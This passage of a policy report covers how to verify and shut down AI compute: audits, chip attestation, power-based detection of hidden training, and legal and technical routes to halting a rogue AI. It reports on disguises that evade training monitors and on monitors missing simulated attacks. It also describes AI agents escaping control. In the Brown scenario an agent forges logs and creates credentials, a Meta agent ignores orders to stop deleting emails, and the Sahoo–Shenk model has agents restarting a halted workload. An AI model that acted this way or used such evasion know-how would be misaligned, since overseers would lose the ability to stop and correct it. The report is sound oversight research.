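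California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is binding but doesn't require an audit. The largest developers must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks and how they protect unreleased model weights. When they release a new frontier model, they must also disclose how far outside evaluators were involved in assessing those risks. They may redact trade secrets if they explain why and keep the full version. Dean and Larsen suggest putting compute disclosures in these frameworks first, then moving them as soon as possible to documents that carry more serious liability, such as a company's financial reports. SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2 percent of annual revenue for any company that has to publish a framework.

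California's legislature has since passed SB 813, a bill to certify independent AI verifiers by 2028. The bill addresses who may audit, but not whether anyone will check compute.

The most intrusive federal proposal is the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft that would place government evaluators inside AI companies. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that the draft has one Republican backer and that most of its measures would take 18 months to start. The evaluators would have the kind of access that AI Futures Project wants for auditors, and they would not depend on the company for their pay. Giving government employees close access to private firms' research, and perhaps to customers' data, is likely to be controversial.

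Cloud providers have no comparable general duty to report on their AI customers. The Commerce Department proposed a limited one in January 2024. American providers would have had to report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. The department had not finalized the rule when Trump revoked the executive order behind it a year later. Amazon and Microsoft, which rent out large amounts of compute to AI developers, are also not among the accord's six signatories. An auditor hired under the accord could see the invoices a developer received from Amazon or Microsoft, but would need that provider's cooperation to check them against its own records.

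## Measurement on the chips and servers themselves

Invoices and job logs are only as reliable as the people who keep them. Measurements of the hardware can partly check these records, because every calculation takes time, draws power and occupies memory on a particular chip. Inspectors need instruments to do this, since they can learn almost nothing about a server's work by looking at it.

Most research on such instruments concerns treaties, where the party suspected of cheating may be a government with its own laboratories. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) sorts 20 mechanisms into four grades of readiness. A "currently deployable" mechanism has at least a working prototype, and a "near-term" one needs engineering but no fundamental research. One that "requires R&D" is plausible but has no working prototype, and a "speculative" one is only a concept.

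### Attestation

Several of the methods rely on attestation, a signed statement by a chip about its identity and software. The manufacturer fuses a secret key into the chip at the factory and certifies the matching public key. When the chip starts, it checks that the manufacturer signed its firmware, the low-level software that runs the chip. It also records a hash of the firmware, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the code changes.

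A verifier who wants a statement sends the chip a random number. The chip puts the number, its own identity and the hash into a report, signs the report with the secret key and returns it. The verifier checks the signature with the public key and compares the hash with a list of approved versions. The random number prevents the owner from reusing an old report.

Nvidia's H100 already has these functions as part of confidential computing, which keeps a customer's data hidden from whoever runs the server. If all 100,000 GPUs in a data center return valid reports, the verifier has good evidence that 100,000 genuine chips were switched on with approved firmware. But a report on the firmware doesn't show what program the chip was running, and the next building could contain another 10,000 chips that the verifier didn't check.

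An attestation report can also cover the program. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) mentions two companies, Mithril Security and EQTY Lab, that were using attestation to build credible records of how a model was trained. A hash shows only that the code is unchanged, so to know what the program does, the verifier would still need to read the code or trust someone who has.

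Large training runs are harder to cover than single chips. In April 2025, confidential computing on GPUs didn't yet support workloads spread across several GPUs, though Nvidia had suggested that its next generation would. Ansari rates workload attestation as near-term if it only has to build on the commercial version, but as requiring R&D if it has to satisfy a regulator.

### When the suspect owns the chip

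Confidential computing was designed for a customer who rents a server and distrusts the software on it. In a compute audit, the party being audited usually owns the machine, and can take a chip to a laboratory, open it and work on it for months. If the owner extracts the chip's secret key, any computer holding that key can sign reports that look genuine.

In *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) point out that researchers have repeatedly broken the protected areas of ordinary processors and have recently found cheap, practical attacks on Nvidia's version. Nvidia says it doesn't try to stop advanced physical attacks. Even the H100 has no sealed log of its own activity, and someone with full control of the server can reset or forge its counters.

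Ansari argues that governance hardware doesn't have to be tamper-proof, as long as tampering leaves evidence. Nuclear inspectors work to a similar standard. This standard seems right for counting compute, since an owner who wanted to hide a large training run would have to alter thousands of chips, and inspectors would need to find only a few of them. It is less reassuring for protecting model weights, because a thief may need to defeat only one chip that holds them.

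### Counting chips and checking where they are

The simplest way to measure is to have inspectors visit a data center, count the chips and install cameras that show whether any leave. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) says this could start immediately, and Ansari also rates it as currently deployable. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements. Seven include on-site inspectors, while only four include checks built into the chips and three include re-running declared work.

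The main difficulty is the labor required. Stargate Abilene's roughly 400,000 GPUs would fill more than 5,500 racks, and at five minutes per rack, one team would need about 460 hours to count them. The team could check a random sample of racks instead. Either way, it would learn how many chips were there on the day of the visit, but not what they were being used for.

Counting chips also requires knowing where they are. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI data that link 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to a named owner. They conclude that as violations require less compute, finding hidden chips will be the first part of an agreement to become unworkable. Better measurement of known chips wouldn't solve this problem.

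Chips could also help establish their own location. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes a method in which a server at a known place sends the chip a short message and times the signed reply. The reply can't travel faster than light, which covers 300 kilometers in a millisecond, so:

- maximum distance in kilometers = 300 × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2

Suppose an exporter says that a chip is in Kuala Lumpur, and a server in Singapore receives the chip's reply 6 milliseconds after sending a request. The chip is then at most 900 kilometers from Singapore, which rules out Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometers away. The bound is larger than the roughly 300 kilometers between Kuala Lumpur and Singapore because light travels more slowly in fiber than in a vacuum, cables rarely run straight, and the chip needs time to sign its reply.

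A slow reply is much less informative. A delay of 20 milliseconds means the chip could be up to 3,000 kilometers from the server, so it could be in Shenzhen, but it could also be in Kuala Lumpur on a congested network. Using several servers helps, because the chip must be within range of all of them. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes how to combine the delays to work out the region where the chip could be.

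This method is also vulnerable to extraction of the secret key. Scher and Thiergart consider this the main security problem, because a device in Kuala Lumpur that had the key could answer for a chip somewhere else. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years, and rates the software version as near-term. Manufacturers could add it to chips through a firmware update. In March 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously approved the Chip Security Act, a bipartisan bill that would require location checks on exported advanced AI chips.

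### Recognizing training from power and temperature

A chip's power use varies with the work it is doing. Training repeats a cycle of calculating and then updating the model's weights, while serving a model involves no weight updates. Ansari wrote in April 2026 that nobody had systematically tested whether monitors could recognize training that an operator was trying to disguise, but several groups have since tested this.

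*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) describes a method that uses nine readings Nvidia GPUs already provide, including power, temperature, clock speed and memory use. Rahman and Tajdari took the readings once a second during 1,404 runs on nine GPU models and used them to train a classifier to distinguish AI training from all other work. Taking the readings didn't measurably slow the work, whereas a method based on a detailed profiling tool increased running time by 1,200 to 5,300 percent. However, the owner's software reports the readings and could falsify them, so the method depends on protective hardware that doesn't exist yet.

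A sensor outside the chip avoids this problem. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cable of a single Nvidia H200. They recorded the current for five seconds at a time while the chip ran 17 language models and 25 other kinds of work, then trained a classifier on the recordings.

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, used the same kind of probe but trained the monitor only on permitted work, so that it flagged anything different. This required no examples of forbidden work, which helps against an operator who finds a new way to disguise it.

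Putting a probe on every GPU in a large data center would take a lot of work. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tested whether one meter for the whole facility could be enough to detect training. In large training runs, thousands of chips calculate together and then exchange results, about once a second. The site's power rises and falls with this cycle, and a meter that takes two readings a second can follow it. The test used simulated data because the researchers had no recordings from a real facility.

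| Study | Ordinary work | Disguised training |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | 98.2% accuracy | at least 90% detected for 15 of 20 families of disguise, 43% in the hardest case |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | 97% accuracy | at least 99% detected for three of four disguises; 48 to 88% for the fourth, or at least 98% with an extra rule |
| Kimpson | one alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work | all 188 hidden episodes detected, after a median of 3 seconds |
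| Kimpson and colleagues (simulation) | at least 96% of training runs detected, with 1% false alarms | the best disguise hid up to 73% of five-minute periods, but at least 87% of such runs were caught within a day |

The four disguises that Gargiulo and Kulp tried slowed training by 28 to 69 percent compared with ordinary training of the same model. In small-scale tests, the disguise that worked best against the facility meter required 93 to 267 percent more compute to reach the same result. An operator who needed three times the compute to hide a training run might give up the idea, or at least need a much larger data center.

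False alarms are a bigger problem than they appear in the table. Kimpson's single false alarm in 8.8 hours came from one GPU. At that rate, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would produce about 11,000 false alarms an hour, though a rate based on a single alarm is very uncertain. Auditors could investigate only when many chips raised an alarm together, since a large training run would involve thousands of chips. The method would then be better at finding large runs than small experiments.

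Kimpson's method needs a recording of permitted work on the operator's own chips. If the operator corrupts that recording, the monitor can miss hidden training while appearing to work normally. Auditors would have to supervise the recording closely, and testing the monitor afterwards with known training runs would expose only some of these failures.

All four studies are about detecting whether a chip is training a model. The rules that Dean and Larsen propose also count running a model in-house for AI research as capabilities work. An AI agent doing research could produce power readings very similar to those of an agent answering a customer. These sensors are therefore much more useful for a rule about training runs than for a cap on research compute.

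### Estimating how much calculation took place

*Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) found that power readings alone give only a weak limit on the total amount of calculation. Every operation uses energy, but how much it uses varies with the number format, the data and the chip's settings, all of which the operator controls.

On Nvidia A100 chips, the theoretical upper limit on hidden work was 116 percent of what the machine could have done in the format the operator had declared. The limit can exceed 100 percent because hidden work could use a faster format. One schedule that the researchers constructed could hide at least 41 percent of capacity. When the verifier could re-run the declared work under the same conditions and impose further restrictions, the upper limit fell to 5.9 percent.

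If the 5.9 percent limit also applied to a cluster of 100,000 H100s, the hidden part could perform about 4.6×10^25 operations in 90 days at the chips' 16-bit peak, more than four times the EU's threshold. The limit is about as large as the 6 percent error that Dean and Larsen expect from audited company records. Using both methods would help if their errors had different causes, but if the operator's false declarations misled both, the second method would add little.

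### Re-running samples of the work

An auditor can check a declared job by running part of it again and comparing the results. For training, the company would save checkpoints at regular intervals and record the data used between them. The auditor would repeat the calculation from one checkpoint and see whether it led to the next.

Checking a small random sample of the work can be enough to detect falsification. Suppose a company divides its work into 10,000 equal segments and falsifies 1 percent of them. An auditor who re-ran 300 randomly chosen segments would have a 95 percent chance of catching at least one false segment, using about 3 percent as much compute as the original work. But the checks could take much longer than the original work if the auditor had far fewer chips. Repeating one hour of work by 10,000 chips would take 100 similar chips more than four days, assuming the job fit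 on them.

The results may also differ slightly even when no one has cheated, because chips add numbers in varying orders, which changes the rounding. The auditor therefore has to allow some difference, but not enough to hide cheating. Ansari rates the related proposals for cryptographic proof of training as requiring R&D.

The re-running must happen somewhere that won't leak the company's model or data. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), proposes small clusters that both sides help to secure. Scher and Thiergart call this "a tall order". Two rival governments would each need to be confident that the other hadn't hidden anything in the building or the chips. Within one country, a company might accept a cluster on its own premises that the auditor had inspected.

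Re-running confirms only that declared work took place. To look for undeclared work, auditors would add up the chip-hours the declared jobs should have needed and compare the total with the hours available. A power meter could help by showing whether chips reported as idle really were idle, which company logs can't show.

### Devices on the network

Chips working on the same job constantly exchange data, so another option is to put monitoring devices called network taps on the cables between them. The taps would copy some of the traffic, and auditors would check whether it matched the declared job. Because the traffic is too fast to examine in full, auditors could choose which links to sample, and when, at random so that the operator couldn't predict what would be checked.

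No one appears to have published results from a trial on a working AI cluster. Baker and colleagues list both the devices and the traffic analysis as open problems, though they expect some versions could be added to existing chips. The strongest versions would need redesigned hardware next to the chips.

A simpler idea is to limit the traffic instead of reading it. Scher and Thiergart describe groups of 128 chips with fast links to one another but only a slow link to everything outside the group. The slow link would be enough for text but not for the updates that chips exchange during training. At 16 bits per weight, one update for a model with 100 billion weights would be about 200 gigabytes. Sending it over a 1-gigabit-per-second link would take 27 minutes, while the same link could carry 31 million tokens of text per second.

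Such a link resembles the cap in the SL5 draft that slows weight theft, so the same hardware might make a site more secure and easier to monitor. But the limit may become less effective against training. Ansari reports that startups have already used methods that exchange much less data to train models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents at ordinary internet speeds.

### Checking what is in memory

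A model has to be in a chip's memory, or be fetched from somewhere else, before the chip can run it. In principle, an auditor could put random data in all the memory that the declared work didn't need, then have the chip run calculations on parts of that data to check whether it was still there. If the chip still held all the random data, its memory would have no room for an undeclared model.

The auditor can check this by timing the answers. An H100 reads its 80 gigabytes of memory in about 24 milliseconds, but fetching the same amount from the server over a standard connection takes more than a second. This difference is the basis of one of four tests that Monfared and colleagues designed for cases where neither the chip nor the server can be trusted. The other three measure how quickly the chip solves puzzles that need various kinds of calculation.

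The results are presented as rough indications of how a chip is being used, not as a guarantee against a determined cheat. A complete check that nothing undeclared is in memory seems to exist only in theory. It would also apply only to the moment of the test, and repeating it often would take time and memory away from useful work.

### Chips built to follow rules

The most ambitious proposal is to build auditing into the hardware. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes a second processor, called a guarantee processor, placed between an AI chip and the outside world. A tamper-proof case encloses both. Trying to open the case would erase the secret keys and could also destroy the chip.

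The guarantee processor would have access to all the data going in and out. It could confirm, for instance, that a training run used fewer than a certain number of operations, without revealing the exact number or anything about the model. It could also encrypt the weights so that only other approved devices could read them. A regulator would then know which machines could run a model, which would help in counting secure compute.

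The same device could enforce rules, such as a limit on the size of the models a chip can help train. Depending on the design, the chip's owner or a group of governments could set these rules. This raises the question of who could disable chips remotely. Petrie and colleagues want the whole design open to public inspection so that nobody can hide a backdoor in it.

Petrie and Aarne estimate that manufacturers might take one to four years to add the feature to all the leading chip designs. Older chips would then remain useful for frontier work for another 2.7 to 3.9 years. If manufacturers started in December 2026, the new chips would finish replacing the old ones sometime between the second half of 2030 and late 2034. The SL5 draft's chip requirements face a similar delay.

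Retrofitting could be quicker, for example by replacing the card that connects a chip to the network with a version that contains the guarantee processor. Scher and Thiergart thought in 2024 that engineers could probably design and test one such device in less than two years. Firmware updates would be faster still, but they would depend on the existing chips' security.

Petrie and Aarne suggest that an extra cost of 1 to 2 percent would be acceptable in typical cases, 5 percent if regulations required it and 20 percent with strong political support. For a $32 billion site like Abilene, that would be $320 million to $640 million, $1.6 billion and $6.4 billion. These are design targets, and the actual cost is unknown because nobody has built the full system. Ansari rates the system as requiring R&D.

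### RAND's six layers

None of these methods is reliable enough to use alone. Baker and colleagues therefore propose six layers of verification, each of which could detect violations on its own if fully developed. They drew on existing research and 18 expert interviews, and considered only projects that use thousands of advanced chips for several months.

| Layer | Source of evidence | Main weakness |
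|---|---|---|
| Chip security features | signed reports and records from the chips | existing chips may be too insecure |
| Network taps | data exchanged between chips | unsolved technical problems, and some new hardware |
| Physical sensors | power and similar readings, combined with re-running | needs a trusted cluster for the analysis |
| Whistleblowers | staff who report violations | depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
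| Interviews | inconsistencies in what staff say | staff may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | spying and intercepted communications | hard for other countries to check |

Independence between layers matters because a trick that defeats one may not work on another. Forging a chip's report doesn't change the reading on a power meter or stop an engineer from talking to an inspector. If three layers each had a 30 percent chance of missing a violation, and their failures were unrelated, all three would miss it less than 3 percent of the time.

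In practice, some failures would be related. Network taps and physical sensors might both depend on the same trusted cluster, and a small group of loyal employees could defeat both interviews and a whistleblower program. If a single weakness had a 10 percent chance of disabling every layer, the chance of a miss would be at least 10 percent however many layers there were. A count of monitored compute should therefore list which layers cover each site and which weaknesses they share, not just the number of layers.

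The layers can also weaken a site's security. Gargiulo and Kulp note that other researchers have used physical signals from chips to work out a model's design and even its weights. A sensitive probe inside an SL5 building would record some of the signals that the building's shielding is meant to contain. The recordings would probably have to stay inside the protected area, and only the conclusions drawn from them could leave.

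Baker and colleagues expect that determined states could get around the three technical layers until much more research is done, but that the layers that rely on people could provide some assurance sooner. Scher and Thiergart similarly found that most of the methods they examined needed years of work, but that physical access could often substitute for missing technology. The 2026 experiments have strengthened the case for physical sensors in particular, although three of the four detection studies used single chips or simulations, and the fourth used machines with at most eight GPUs.

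### A shared source of measurements

The field most obviously lacks labeled recordings from large, working clusters. Leading AI companies run such clusters but are unlikely to publish what each one was doing. Individual researchers can label recordings of their own jobs, but they have only a few chips. The research community is also still small. FAR.AI's *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) reports that just over 100 researchers and engineers attended a May meeting on how outsiders can obtain trustworthy evidence about AI systems.

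In September 2026, a researcher working on these methods proposed that publicly funded clusters fill the gap with a shared measurement observatory. The clusters would publish the readings their GPUs already produce, labeled as training, serving or non-AI work. Power sensors, network taps and attestation could be added later. A natural starting point would be Alps, a Swiss cluster with more than 10,000 Nvidia GH200 processors that was used to develop the open model Apertus. Secrecy matters less there because the developers have already released the model's weights and training data.

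Recordings from honest volunteers would show how often a facility meter raises false alarms on real work, which researchers have so far only been able to simulate. However, the operators who volunteer are likely to be those who raise the least concern, and a company could join to look cooperative and then resist stricter checks.

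## Whether AI compute can be shut down in time

Sensors and audited records can show that a machine is doing something it shouldn't, but somebody then has to stop it. Time to stop is the time from the first sign of trouble until the hardware no longer runs the model. It has four parts:

- time to stop = detecting + deciding + ordering + executing

Detecting means noticing a problem and tracing it to particular machines. Deciding means agreeing to halt them. Ordering means getting a valid instruction to someone who can carry it out, and executing means halting the machines.

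Suppose a hospital notices strange logins. They come from an AI agent (a program that uses a model to act on its own) running in a rented data center in another state.

| Step | What happens | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting | investigators connect the logins to the agent and find the building | 3 days |
| Deciding | the firm using the agent, the model's developer and officials argue about halting it | 1 day |
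| Ordering | a court issues an order and an officer delivers it | 2 days |
| Executing | staff switch off the racks | 10 minutes |

The total is six days and ten minutes. Agreeing in advance to limit the argument to half an hour would save almost a day, compared with nine minutes for a switch that worked in one minute.

Whether six days is fast enough depends on what the model could do in that time. A 2-terabyte model could send out about 32 copies of its own weights over a link of 1 gigabit per second, but only about a third of one copy if the link were capped at 10 megabits per second. A tight cap on outgoing data therefore gives a site much more time to shut down before a full copy gets out.

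### Alarms and decisions

All four steps can be quick if one person handles them. In early 2026, an AI agent belonging to Summer Yue, whose job at Meta is to make sure AI agents behave as intended, began deleting her emails in bulk. Fortune (2026) reports that it ignored her repeated instructions to stop, so she had to shut it down. She was watching when it happened, knew where the agent was running and needed nobody's permission to stop it.

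OpenAI has tried to shorten the first two steps since its models broke into Hugging Face in July. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes an AI monitor that reads the agents' written reasoning and alerts staff to anything dangerous. Staff must then pause the activity unless they identify the alert as a false alarm within 30 minutes. This is a good rule because staff who can't agree must pause the agent rather than let it keep running. OpenAI wants to eventually make shutdown fully automatic in severe cases.

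OpenAI says its new monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models got into Hugging Face. But OpenAI designed the system after studying that incident, so this is weak evidence of how well it would detect an unfamiliar one.

Detection is probably the least reliable step. In its risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, an older model, Anthropic described testing its monitors on 40 simulated attacks, ten times each. The monitors missed half of the attacks in all ten runs and caught only eight in all ten. METR later spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring system and found several new vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic has fixed.

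The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* proposes adopting a warning method that intelligence agencies use to track emerging threats. Analysts decide beforehand which signs would indicate a developing threat. This could speed up decisions as well as detection, since officials would already have agreed on which signs should worry them.

### The Brown University study

The most detailed study of the later steps is *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), from Brown University's Climate Solutions Lab. It examines whether American authorities could stop an AI system that had escaped its operators' control. It covers only U.S. authority over facilities where developers or other companies run American frontier models for users. It excludes international coordination, controls inside the models and the general security of the grid. It also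 excludes ordinary breakdowns and deliberate misuse by a person, because in those cases officials can order an owner to act.

The study arranges the possible responses as a ladder, with the least drastic first.

| Step | Action | Who acts | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Detect and monitor | developer or the company using the model | the system hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely enough |
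| 2 | Voluntarily disconnect it from networks or revoke its credentials | developer, cloud provider | the agent has credentials that no human knows about |
| 3 | Shut down the model | developer | copies are running on machines the developer doesn't control |
| 4 | Shut down the facility | data center operator | the operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised, and a court order takes time |
| 5 | Force a disconnection from the internet | network companies, internet exchanges, site operator | officials miss one of many connections, or their legal powers are unsuitable or untested |
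| 6 | Cut grid power | utility, grid operator, government | backup power keeps the site running, or the agent uses compute abroad |

Cutting power comes last because it is the least precise and most expensive response. It is needed only if the earlier steps fail, and Colgan and colleagues give four reasons they might: the developer may be unwilling to act, the developer may be unable to act, the system may have turned the developer's own credentials and monitoring against it, or people may not agree quickly enough that they have lost control. These failures could easily occur together, because a capable system could cause all of them by deceiving or threatening the people in charge.

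The scenario is deliberately less than catastrophic. A mid-sized firm licenses a frontier model, adapts it into an agent for commercial hacking work and runs it in rented data center space. Over several weeks the agent breaks into a few hundred organizations, including hospitals and utilities, and creates new credentials for itself. It extracts payments disguised as consulting fees and gives the firm false logs, so the firm's monitoring shows nothing wrong. The model's developer can't control the adapted agent or the hardware.

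Colgan and colleagues chose a case of this size because officials might quickly disregard legal obstacles in a threat to civilization, but probably not in a crime wave. They conclude that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut the power fast enough. If the companies involved didn't act voluntarily, the realistic route would be through the courts, and the grid would be "at best a weak backstop". Most companies would presumably switch off the machines once they understood what was happening, so these legal limits matter mainly when a company refuses, can't be reached or doesn't believe the warning.

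The study identifies five ways a shutdown order could fail, including difficulty locating the agent's hardware, backup power at the site, and several legal and institutional uncertainties. Locating the hardware could be especially slow if the agent runs at a small site. The study also finds that current policy proposals focus on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how to carry out the decision.

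### When data centers lose the grid

Colgan and colleagues point to two recent events in which backup power kept data centers running after they lost their grid connection. The regional grid operator PJM has described three such events in Virginia, the largest on July 22, 2026. At 7:56 that morning, a mechanical failure took a high-voltage line out of service. Nearby data centers responded to the disturbance by disconnecting from the grid and switching to their own generators. The drop in demand raised the voltage, which caused a second group to disconnect. The grid lost about 3,800 megawatts of demand, more than three times what Stargate Abilene will draw at full size.

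About 1,500 megawatts of data center load disconnected from the grid in the same way on July 10, 2024, and again on February 17, 2025. In the 2024 event, according to the American Public Power Association, the data centers' own controls disconnected all of the load after a series of faults that each lasted less than a tenth of a second. Bauer (2025), in *Data Center Event*, counted about 60 separate connection points, which lost between 2 and 85 megawatts each. NERC, which sets reliability standards for the North American grid, reported in its *Incident Review* that the data centers' owners confirmed they had switched to backup power.

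None of these was an attempt to shut anything down, but they show that if a utility cut off a data center's power and did nothing else, the site would probably switch to its backup generators, as it would in any power failure.

Backup power can last long enough to significantly delay a shutdown. In July 2026, a small off-grid data center in Virginia ran on diesel generators when its gas turbines were out of service for 24 hours, according to Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* (2026). Officials could try to block fuel deliveries, but that would require a separate order to another company.

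Some of the largest AI sites have much less backup power than they need at full load, so losing grid power would stop most of their work. The computers still running could be enough to run a dangerous model. For example, if a one-gigawatt site had 20 megawatts of backup power, enough for only 2 percent of its computers, it could still run about 130 racks, or more than 9,000 GPUs.

Other sites would rely mainly on power generated on site. Axios reports that the risk analysis firm Occam Edge tracks 12 such projects, with about 10.6 gigawatts of announced capacity. A utility couldn't cut power to a fully off-grid site. Officials might be able to cut off the gas supply instead, but they would need a separate legal basis.

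A sudden shutdown can also disturb the grid. After the July event, PJM had to cut generation quickly to match the lower demand and took nine minutes to restore the balance, well within the 30 minutes the reliability standards allow. An authority cutting off many large sites at once should still warn the grid operator first, because the swings in voltage and frequency can damage equipment.

### Existing powers are for power shortages

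American officials and utilities have some emergency powers over data centers' electricity, but these were designed to prevent blackouts. A Texas law, which pv magazine calls a "kill switch" law, lets utilities forcibly disconnect large noncritical users during grid emergencies. It isn't clear that utilities could use the law to stop a dangerous AI when the grid had enough electricity.

PJM, which serves 67 million people from Washington to Chicago, has even less authority over data centers. In August 2026 it proposed an emergency procedure under which utilities would reduce or transfer data centers' demand before cutting off households. Slashdot reports that PJM said it had no authority to curtail power to those sites and would need individual states to cooperate.

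Federal emergency orders can lead data centers to switch to backup generators, which keeps them running. In January 2026, PJM asked for an order under section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act that would direct certain customers to run their backup generation, according to its *Notice Regarding Behind the Meter Emergency Procedure* (2026). Combs (2026), in *Emergency order by US to 'prevent blackouts' could affect data centres*, reports that an October order also let a power distributor direct large customers to use backup power if needed.

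These powers may even make a later shutdown harder, because companies that expect to lose grid power have good reason to make sure they can run without it. Amazon, for example, rewired its Mississippi data centers after the utility Entergy warned that it would have to take them off the grid at peak times, according to The Information's *How Amazon Rewired Its Data Centers After Mississippi Power Warning*.

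The government may not want a shutdown either. In June 2026 the Justice Department intervened on xAI's side in a lawsuit by the NAACP, a civil rights organization, over the power source for Colossus 2. Scientific American reports that the department argued that shutting down the power source would threaten AI innovation and national security. The department might well take a different view if an AI were out of control, but officials who have told a court that a site is vital to national security may hesitate longer before ordering it to stop.

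Lost revenue is another reason to hesitate before a shutdown. According to the energy-data firm Cleanview, AI data centers can earn $10 million to $12 million a year per megawatt, so a day's halt at a one-gigawatt site could cost about $30 million. *Can't we just unplug it?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, adds that people may come to depend on an AI system so heavily that they can't easily do without it. A hospital that used the halted model to schedule surgery, for example, would want it back quickly. The essay treats faster ways to shut down servers and data centers as a minor remedy at best.

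### Technical proposals for halting AI

Researchers have proposed several other ways to halt AI without relying on the grid. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) grade many of them on technical readiness. They found no technical obstacle to tracking chip shipments, inspecting data centers or imposing controls at the data center, which could include kill switches for the chips. Location tracking and usage limits built into the chips received the lowest grade, which is for methods that have no working prototype. Ansari (2026) was more optimistic about a software version of location tracking.

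Location records could shorten the first step by days by showing investigators which building to go to, although they don't stop any machines. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* also recommends placing inspectors alongside the staff of labs and data centers. An inspector already in the building could confirm within minutes that the machines had stopped.

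Chips could also be designed to stop by default. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed chips that would run only with a valid operating license, so an authority could halt them by refusing to renew it. Axios reports that versions of this technology exist but that the think tank says they would need hardening against sophisticated attempts to bypass them.

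The length of a chip's license limits how quickly an authority can shut the chip down by refusing to renew it. With a 30-day license, a chip could keep running for up to 30 days after the authority decided to stop it, or 15 days on average if the decision came at a random time. A one-hour license would allow a much faster shutdown, but a licensing system outage of more than an hour could halt every chip that depended on it.

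*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button" that combines licensing, a global chip registry, limits on total computation and other controls. Large clusters above a set threshold could shut down automatically or on a remote command. Al Ramiah and colleagues acknowledge that some of the mechanisms aren't ready, particularly those that need hardware changes. The main aim is to prevent dangerous training runs, so the pause would be much less effective against an already trained model running on a few hundred chips.

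Barnett and colleagues call their plan for that later stage "Last-minute Wake-up". Governments would first deal with an acute emergency, then set up worldwide monitoring of compute and possibly switch some chips off entirely. Their other new plan, a halt to the production of AI chips, might be easier to verify but would leave every existing chip running.

Few of these methods have been used. OpenAI stopped its riskier workloads after the Hugging Face break-in, which is probably the best recent example of a developer halting its own models on a large scale. Salesforce's MuleSoft sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that can block the credentials an agent needs for anything from a single request to a company's whole account. MuleSoft says the block holds even if the agent tries to evade it, but the product presumably can't block credentials it has no record of. Nationwide use of license-controlled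 AI chips and an international pause are still only proposals.

### A switch that nobody has tested

A data center with an emergency power switch may still have no evidence of how long a shutdown would take. The switch might cut only the grid supply, or the only person authorized to use it might be asleep. A useful drill would begin with an unannounced alarm, cover all four steps and include the backup generators.

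One successful drill isn't strong evidence that a site can be shut down in time. Even if a site passed 20 independent drills in a row, its true failure rate could still be as high as 14 percent at the usual 95 percent confidence level. At one drill every three months, 20 drills would take five years. Testing one hall at a time would produce results faster and cost less, but it wouldn't show whether staff could stop the whole site.

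Exercises on paper can improve the decision step. RAND has run exercises on the aftermath of human-level AI, including a "robot insurgency" scenario described in *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues). Such exercises can reveal that nobody knows who should give a shutdown order, but they can't test whether the machines would shut down.

The machines also have to stay off. Data center software normally restarts failed jobs, sometimes on different machines, because customers pay for a service that keeps working. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (Sahoo and Shenk, 2026) shows how this could undo a lawful shutdown, using a small model worked through by hand. In the model, five AI agents manage military computing infrastructure, and the government has just stopped a dangerous workload.

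From the normal starting point, none of the five agents can restart the workload alone. But the scheduling agent can label the workload critical and create a standby copy, which the stop order doesn't cover because the copy didn't exist when the government issued the order. The agent responsible for keeping services running can then start the copy, while the official record still shows that the stop order was accepted. Of the 31 combinations of one or more agents, 10 can restart the workload. Sahoo and Shenk ran no experiment, so this shows that reviewing each agent separately could miss the problem, but not how often the problem would occur in practice.

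Sahoo and Shenk suggest stating in advance how soon a stop must take effect, how long it must last, which failures it must survive and what independent evidence would confirm it. They also want a way to order the shutdown without relying on the system being stopped, because a command sent through a login system that the agent has already taken over would be useless.

### Stopping every copy

Stopping a site is much easier than stopping a model, because developers run copies of popular models in many places. Suppose a model runs at 40 sites and each has a 95 percent chance of stopping on time. If the failures are independent, the chance that all 40 stop on time is 13 percent. Stopping the model takes as long as stopping its slowest site, which may be one that nobody knows about.

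Colgan and colleagues assume in their analysis that the agent can't quickly set itself up elsewhere, but they accept that some agents seem able to move rapidly to almost any device. Cutting the power is unlikely to work if an agent can move faster than people can detect it and order a shutdown.

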